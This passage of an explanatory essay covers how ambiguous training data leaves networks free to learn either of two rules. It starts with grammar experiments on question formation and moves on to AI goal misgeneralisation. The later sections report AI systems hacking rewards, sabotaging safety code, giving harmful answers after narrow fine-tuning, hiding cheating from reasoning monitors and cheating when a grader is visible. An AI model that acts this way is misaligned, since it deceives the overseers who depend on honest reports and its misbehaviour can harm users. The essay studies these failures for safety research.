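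DuSell and Cotterell left the German passive task out of their main results for this reason. An ordinary transformer trained from scratch moved the right noun 99.7% of the time but almost never produced a whole sentence that followed either rule. They also found that the answer key had wrong forms for "lion" and "raven", and that some sentences have two correct passives because *den Löwen* can mean one lion or, after a preposition, several. The near-perfect scores of pretrained models on German passives are therefore poor evidence of a hierarchical bias.

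German questions may contain a similar cue. In *Ihr Molch, der gegessen hat, kann lächeln* ("Your newt, who has eaten, can smile"), the relative clause ends with its auxiliary, *hat*, followed by a comma, while the main auxiliary, *kann*, comes before its verb. A network could front whichever auxiliary has no comma after it. This rule fits the training questions and also gives the right answer here. Transformers do better on German questions than on English ones. Ahuja and colleagues suggest this is because the German grammar is structurally richer, but the comma could also be part of the reason, which would be easy to test by removing it from the data.

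The test on English passives has a smaller flaw. In some of its sentences, the second noun and the object are the same word, so moving either one counts as correct. One of DuSell and Cotterell's networks scored 75.8% for the hierarchical rule and 27.6% for the linear rule, which add up to more than 100%.

In tense reinflection, the first noun of every sentence is the main verb's subject, so a model can choose the right verb form by agreeing with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues doubted their own sequence-to-sequence result for this reason. Their internal measurements suggested a shortcut, but test sentences in which the first noun isn't the subject would have settled the question more directly. In *Near the yaks my zebra by the newts swims*, the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, so only agreement with the singular subject, *zebra*, gives *swims*.

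The two standard tasks also differ in how new their test sentences are. When Ahuja and colleagues removed the copies from both training sets, accuracy on the withheld questions fell sharply, while accuracy on tense reinflection barely changed. They suspect this is because the question test then contains a type of sentence the network has never seen. The tense test contains familiar structures in which only the mix of singular and plural nouns is new, so success on it is weaker evidence of how a network handles unfamiliar structure.

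### How one model can look both hierarchical and linear

Whole-sentence accuracy demands more than first-word accuracy, because the network must also remove the fronted auxiliary from its old place and copy everything else correctly. DuSell and Cotterell measured both, and the results can differ enormously:

| Network and task | Ordinary test sentences, whole | Withheld questions, right first word | Withheld questions, whole, hierarchical | Withheld questions, whole, linear |
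|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, English | 99.9% | 64.5% | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| Transformer, German | 99.6% | 86.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Transformer with a nondeterministic stack, German | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, German | 23.4% | 99.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, English | 0.3% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The English transformer can look hierarchical when judged by the first words of its questions but linear when judged by whole questions. Dividing the whole-question score by the first-word score shows how this happens. If the network starts with the right auxiliary, it completes the hierarchical question with probability 0.005/0.645, or less than 1%. If it starts with the wrong one, it completes the linear question with probability 0.112/0.355, or about 32%. Choosing an auxiliary to front and deleting one are separate steps, and a network can handle them differently. This network often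 fronts the right auxiliary but rarely completes the hierarchical question, perhaps because it still tends to delete the first auxiliary regardless of which one it fronted.

Neither measure is simply better. A network can get a whole question wrong by swapping two nouns, an error that has no bearing on which rule it learned. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study who repeated the main auxiliary would also have scored badly on whole sentences, although their errors fitted a hierarchical rule.

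The LSTM rows show why ordinary accuracy has to be checked first. The English LSTM had learned almost nothing, and its 49.7% is what a network gets by splitting its guesses evenly between the two auxiliaries. The German LSTM chose the right auxiliary nearly every time but failed on most ordinary sentences. DuSell and Cotterell therefore limited their main comparison to networks with at least 90% accuracy on the ordinary test.

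The way a network produces its answer matters as well. Most earlier studies used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. DuSell and Cotterell instead average the probability that the network assigns to the right answer:

expected accuracy = (1/N) × Σ p(right answer | statement),

where N is the number of test sentences. Suppose a network gives the main auxiliary a probability of 0.51 and the first auxiliary 0.49 on every sentence. Its greedy accuracy is 100% and its expected accuracy is 51%. If a little more training reverses the two probabilities, greedy accuracy drops to 0% while expected accuracy drops by two points. Greedy decoding can therefore make a slight preference look like a firm rule, and a slight change look like a sudden switch.

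Two networks can also have the same expected accuracy for different reasons. A network that gives the main auxiliary a probability of 0.65 on every sentence gets 65%, and so does one that gives it a probability of 1 on 65% of sentences and 0 on the rest. The first has a weak general preference for the main auxiliary, while the second is probably following some other rule that agrees with the hierarchical one about two thirds of the time. Their greedy accuracies are 100% and 65%, so reporting both measures is worthwhile.

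Tests with pairs of finished sentences have different weaknesses. The model only has to rate one of two questions as more probable, so any difference between them can affect the result. *Did the man who the boy see will leave?* contains the odd sequence *see will*, and the correct question contains *see leave*. Which of these a model rates as less probable may depend on word counts. When a test looks only at the first word of a generated question, awkward sequences later in the question can't affect the result. The model may still favor auxiliaries that commonly begin questions, as some large models did when they avoided negative ones. If a model does well on both kinds of test, its success is less likely to be due to either weakness.

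### Building stronger evidence

Each of the following results excludes a different explanation of a high score:

| Result | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Near-perfect accuracy on ordinary test sentences | The network has not learned the task and is guessing |
| Clearly higher accuracy than an n-gram model trained on the same text | Neighbouring words are enough |
| Success on sentences where named rival rules fail | Those particular rivals |
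| Success on new clause types and deeper nesting | A rule tied to one kind of clause or a fixed number of auxiliaries |
| Success on a different kind of task | A trick that works for one construction |
| The same result across many random seeds and checkpoints | A lucky run, or a lucky moment in an unstable one |
| Internal changes that alter answers as the rule predicts | A different mechanism that gives the same answers |

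Researchers should name the rival rules before they see the results. So many rules fit an ambiguous training set that somebody can always find one afterwards that matches whatever the network did. A rival named in advance makes a definite prediction that can fail. Nobody can list every rule, but researchers can include the simple ones, such as choosing the first auxiliary, the second, the last, the one after a noun, or the one that most often begins questions.

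A second task helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. German questions add little to English ones if both let the network identify relative clauses by a word or comma at their edge. Verb agreement is more useful because it involves no movement. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks failed this test, because even those that fronted the main auxiliary made verbs agree with the nearest noun.

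The number of seeds limits what a study can claim about a type of network. If only 55% of seeds lead to the hierarchical rule, five runs will still all succeed about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five successes out of five are compatible with a method that fails almost half the time. With 50 successes out of 50, the same calculation puts the success rate above roughly 94%. To find out what a single trained model does, experimenters need to test it on more kinds of sentence, and training other seeds doesn't help.

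Experiments on a network's internals can show whether it uses the relation the rule refers to. For example, an experimenter might use verb agreement to find the internal feature that connects a subject with its verb. In *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, that feature should connect *walrus* with *does*. The experimenter could then edit the feature to connect *walrus* with *doesn't* instead, and have the network turn the sentence into a question. If the question begins with *Doesn't*, the network was using the connection to choose the auxiliary. If it still begins with *Does*, the network was using something else, such as a count. Ahuja and colleagues pruned attention heads, which shows that some parts matter for an answer but not what those parts compute.

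Berwick and colleagues would also ask which meanings a model gives a sentence. *The senator called the donor from Texas* has two meanings, because either the donor or the call could be from Texas. It can't mean that the senator is from Texas. On this view, an ungrammatical question is a string with no meanings. One could test part of this in models trained on statements and questions by asking them to turn a question back into a statement. Given *Can eagles that fly eat?*, a model that has learned the hierarchical rule should recover *Eagles that fly can eat* and give almost no probability to *Eagles that can fly eat*.

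### Can a finite network have the rule at all?

The hierarchical rule has no limit on nesting, but every network does. Consider agreement in

The walrus that the yaks that the newt amuses admire sings.

Three subjects come first, and their verbs follow in reverse order. A reader has to remember whether each subject without its verb yet is singular or plural. With d such subjects there are 2ᵈ possible combinations. A memory of b bits can distinguish only 2ᵇ states, so it can't handle every sentence with more than b such subjects. A recurrent network whose hidden state has 256 numbers of 32 bits each has 8,192 bits, so with 8,193 subjects it must confuse some sentences with others, however it was trained.

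That limit is far too high to matter in practice; people find even three levels of nesting hard. A transformer keeps separate numbers for every word, so its memory grows with the sentence, but it has a fixed number of layers to combine phrases. Even an unlimited stack is not enough for the question task. DuSell and Cotterell note that if statements could nest without limit, no context-free grammar could generate the sequences made of a statement and its question, because the question has to repeat the statement's words in their original order.

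Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, what the speaker does with limited memory and attention. A person who gets lost in the sentence about the walrus, the yaks and the newt still knows that verbs agree with their subjects. Similarly, a pocket calculator that runs out of digits still does addition, because it uses the same procedure for every column and would handle longer numbers with more room.

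It seems fair to make the same allowance for networks, but it could excuse any failure. A network might have one procedure that it reuses at every level until it runs out of memory. Or it might have learned one pattern for sentences with a single relative clause and another for sentences with two, but none for three. Tests up to two levels can't distinguish these possibilities. Tests on sentences with more levels than those in training give better evidence. If the network reuses one procedure, accuracy should decline gradually as the number of subjects still without verbs grows, and the parts of the network that matter at one level should matter at the next. If it has learned separate patterns, accuracy should collapse at the first depth missing from training, even in short sentences.

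As in the standard test, the training data should include deeply nested sentences as copying examples but leave out their question forms. Passing at three levels of nesting would justify the claim that a network follows the hierarchical rule up to that depth, for the clause types in the test. Extending the claim to ten levels would require evidence that the network handles each level in the same way, which accuracy alone can't provide.

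## Does the same ambiguity arise when AI systems are trained towards a goal?

The same ambiguity arises when developers train an AI system towards a goal by rewarding the behaviour they want. The system can earn the same rewards by pursuing a different goal that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. Researchers have shown this most clearly in simple video games. Evidence from large language models is harder to interpret because the training signal is sometimes wrong rather than ambiguous, rewarding the unintended behaviour more than the intended behaviour.

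In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that it receives more reward. A proxy is a goal that usually coincides with the intended one. The ambiguity is complete if, in every training situation, the actions that best achieve the proxy also best achieve the intended goal. The table compares the question rules with three similar cases.

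| Training examples | Rule the training was meant to teach | Another rule that fits | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with no relative clause on the subject | Front the main auxiliary | Front the first auxiliary | Questions with a relative clause on the subject |
| Game levels with a coin at the right-hand end | Get the coin | Go right | Levels with the coin elsewhere |
| Videos that people understand correctly | Say what happened | Say what a viewer would believe | Videos that fool people |
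| Requests for code, answered with insecure code | Write insecure code | Give harmful answers of all kinds | Requests unrelated to code |

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The trained agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but the goal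 does not.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect better dodging, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it partly learned the goal.

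When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and higher percentages helped further. Varying the layout of the training levels had not helped, because the coin was still always at the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to generalise to coins in any position.

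Other proxies were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to that corner. Placing the cheese randomly within a larger region around the corner improved their behaviour, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. It preferred colour to shape, but its training rewards were consistent with either choice, as in the earlier example of the blue triangle called a *blick*.

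The CoinRun agents could have learned either to go right or to go to the wall, so Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the wall to find out which. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether the coin was there made no noticeable difference. The agent had therefore learned a different proxy from the critic, even though it learns from the critic's estimates.

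Calling any of this a wrong goal requires evidence that the agent has a goal at all and is not just failing. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

The probability of an agent's path can be calculated on the assumption that the agent has a goal, by averaging over possible goals R weighted by their prior probabilities η(R), or that it has none, by averaging over programs d that have no goal. One test in a small grid world used a path that led to the target's old position after the target had been moved. The negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30, so the path was about eight million times as probable if the agent had a goal. For an agent that got stuck, they were 72 and 69, which slightly favours having no goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical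 in larger environments. It serves a similar purpose to checking a network's ordinary accuracy before saying that the network follows the linear rule.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

The coin and the end of the level are easy to tell apart. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a hypothetical case in which people may be unable to tell the intended rule from the unintended one, and the unintended rule may also be simpler. An AI system guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions might lead to a thief replacing the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera. To forecast that image correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the theft. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the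 room?" from the predictor's internal numbers.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter could get all of these right by translating the predictor's information into human terms, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. It could also act as a human simulator, working out what a person would believe after watching the video. Both have the same training errors, but after an undetectable theft the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel any training examples, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

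Disambiguating examples help less here than in CoinRun. Someone could tamper with the camera to fool other people, then label the example with the right answer. That would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still be wrong about tricks that no person understands, and nobody can label those cases.

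Penalising complexity can favour the human simulator over the direct translator when the predictor is large. The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, but the size of that model does not depend on the predictor, whereas translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to specify, and the translator takes one number for every thousand in the predictor. The simulator is then simpler whenever the predictor has more than a billion numbers. A penalty on computing time runs into a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues found that idea more hopeful.

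Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later review of proposed solutions, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video.

All these arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, so their arguments do not show how often real training would produce a human simulator. They also think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

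### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task does not determine how widely it will apply what it learns. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "give harmful answers of all kinds", and the model's behaviour was often closer to the second.

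The same thing can happen with harmless data. Some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, such as *Brown Titlark* for the American pipit. It began to answer other questions like a person of that period, for instance saying that a woman's place is in the home. A likely reason is that old bird names and old opinions come from the same kind of writer in the pretraining text.

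If a narrow rule fits the data just as well, a model might learn it in a different training run. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, changed the learning schedule to look for such a rule, but found no strong run that had similar or lower training error and behaved better on unrelated questions. They tested only one narrow fine-tuning task, so such solutions may still exist. They could also predict how well aligned a model's answer to a test question would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on that question before fine-tuning. This suggests that earlier training partly determines where the harm appears.

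A small change to the training examples can prevent the effect. When the user asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity assignment, the model could learn to write it without becoming harmful in general. The code is just as insecure, but the request gives an innocent reason for writing it, so the examples no longer suggest a malicious author.

Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the task as intended. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat in this way on programming tasks. It also began to deceive people and sabotaged code for a safety study. Further training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming.

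*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* also describes a narrower result, which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported in August 2026. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and it went on to cheat on other graded tasks. When nothing suggested grading, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, just as the ordinary model did, but it agreed to help when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. It had apparently learned something like "do whatever scores well when there is a score", which a test without a visible grader would have missed.

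It is unclear why cheating spread in one experiment and stayed confined to graded tasks in the other. The essay suggests that a model may not generalise from cheating if it treats cheating as an accepted part of its training. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist proposes that quick habits, such as a style of writing, carry over to ordinary use, while multi-step plans for getting a reward do not. No experiment has decisively tested either explanation.

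### Asking for bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers use the effect of context deliberately. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) applied this to the insecure code. When the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model did not show emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts.

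A separate study with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested how this works, using training answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did after ordinary training, but hardly any briefer. This is probably because training teaches only what the prompt has not already brought about. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are brief before training, compared with 80% of the training answers. Ordinary training must make up the 60-point difference. If an instruction already raises the model to 80%, there is no difference to make up, and the model returns to about 20% once the instruction is removed. If the instruction raises it to 95%, training reduces brevity and may leave the model less brief than it was before training. The researchers found a case of this kind.

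The method therefore depends on whether the instruction works. In the *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) experiments, such instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the original models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the most effective told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

Inoculation also does not stop a model from learning the unwanted behaviour. In the insecure-code experiment, the model behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the unwanted behaviour back. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought it back to some degree, so prompts that merely resembled the training setting could still make the model misbehave.

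In Anthropic's experiment with cheating on programming tasks, prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. This makes sense given which rules fit the training data. Each rewarded cheat fits both "follow the instructions" and "cheat whenever possible" if the prompt allows cheating, but only the second rule if the prompt forbids it.

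### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor that text for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

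Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise means 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, then unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure is based on a count of words, so it overstates how many hacks went unmentioned, and it doesn't show that the total grew.

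This small run was not part of any production model. In a comparable run after Google had stopped making the model's reasoning visible, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The case differs from the question task, though, because the two ways of avoiding the penalty were probably not equally rewarded. A successful shortcut still earns the reward for the task, so hiding it would earn more reward than giving it up. Similarly, the skin-lesion classifier that used doctors' ink marks would have scored worse without its shortcut.

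Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to a passage quoted in the review *Gemini 4 Argon*. The mistake is evidently easy to make, since the title *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at another company.

### Can tests settle which solution a model has learned?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that testing a model's behaviour is not enough, because networks that perform alike in training can work differently inside. Most methods for making AI systems safe, including fine-tuning and training on human feedback, work by changing the training data, so developers need to understand how data shapes a model's inner workings.

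They add that a model might not learn the intended behaviour even if only that behaviour fits the training data perfectly. Human values involve many exceptions, and the model could instead learn a simpler approximation that fits slightly worse, as singular learning theory allows. Compressing a model to run on a phone might make this more likely, because compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions also affect which situations it learns from, so its designers do not fully control the data.

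One objection Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider is that trial and error will remain sufficient, as it has been for making AI systems more capable. They respond that engineers built early steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe as rising pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents. The comparison makes their worry reasonable, but it does not show at what point trial and error would fail for AI.

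Others think nobody will be able to understand large models well enough, so effort should go into safeguards around them and into policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond that existing methods have found many interpretable features inside language models, but they concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. The grammar experiments give some support to this doubt, because even in a transformer with only 48 attention heads, researchers could not establish whether the two question rules were separate mechanisms or shared most of their parts.

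A behavioural test can tell two rules apart when someone has thought of the rival rule and can build a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues, for example, distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall" by changing the wall and watching the agent.

Testing is less able to tell two rules apart when one of them refers to testing itself. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% on a new benchmark with 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a rate of 4.1%. These low rates fit both "do not cheat" and "do not cheat when this looks like a test". The second rule is a realistic possibility because some models can recognise tests. According to the *Gemini 4 Argon* review, Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, with unclear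 effects on its results.

Evidence from inside the model could help here. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and the company has built probes that detect it. But if people choose the examples used to build a probe, it may learn to detect only the kinds of hacking that people recognise, which would be the human simulator problem again.

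### What carries over from the grammar experiments

The value of disambiguating data carries over best. A few randomly placed coins changed what the CoinRun agents learned, much as a few disambiguating questions raised the accuracy of small networks. But such examples must be labelled or rewarded correctly, and large-scale training does not guarantee this. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026, and that a review then found problems in more than 10% of the environments. If a faulty environment rewards cheating, its examples favour the wrong rule over the intended one.

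So far, there is less evidence of large differences between random seeds when AI systems are trained towards a goal. Langosco and colleagues saw the same proxies across several seeds, and Zhang and colleagues tried different schedules without getting a strong narrow solution. This may be because one rule is much easier to learn than the other in these cases, while the two question rules are closer in difficulty for a transformer. Qin and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of their small transformers, but developers of the largest models cannot afford to do the same, so they could miss a rare outcome.

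As in the question task, a single network trained towards a goal can produce either of two behaviours. Researchers had to switch off attention heads to bring out each rule in the question task, but a sentence in the prompt was enough to change the behaviour of the inoculated models and Anthropic's cheating model. Someone who guesses the right prompt can therefore find the hidden behaviour more easily, but it is also easier to trigger by accident.

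Linguists studying question formation know the right answer in advance, but designers training an AI system towards a goal may not. Linguists can state the hierarchical question rule in a sentence, and a short program can generate 10,000 statements for which the linear rule gives the wrong question. CoinRun's designers likewise know that they want the agent to get the coin, and they can put it wherever they like. There is no comparable set of test cases for a goal like "be honest and helpful". Its designers may disagree about what it requires in unusual situations, and they have to guess what a hidden proxy is before they can build a test to reveal it. In the diamond example, they may not even be able to tell whether the system's answer was right.
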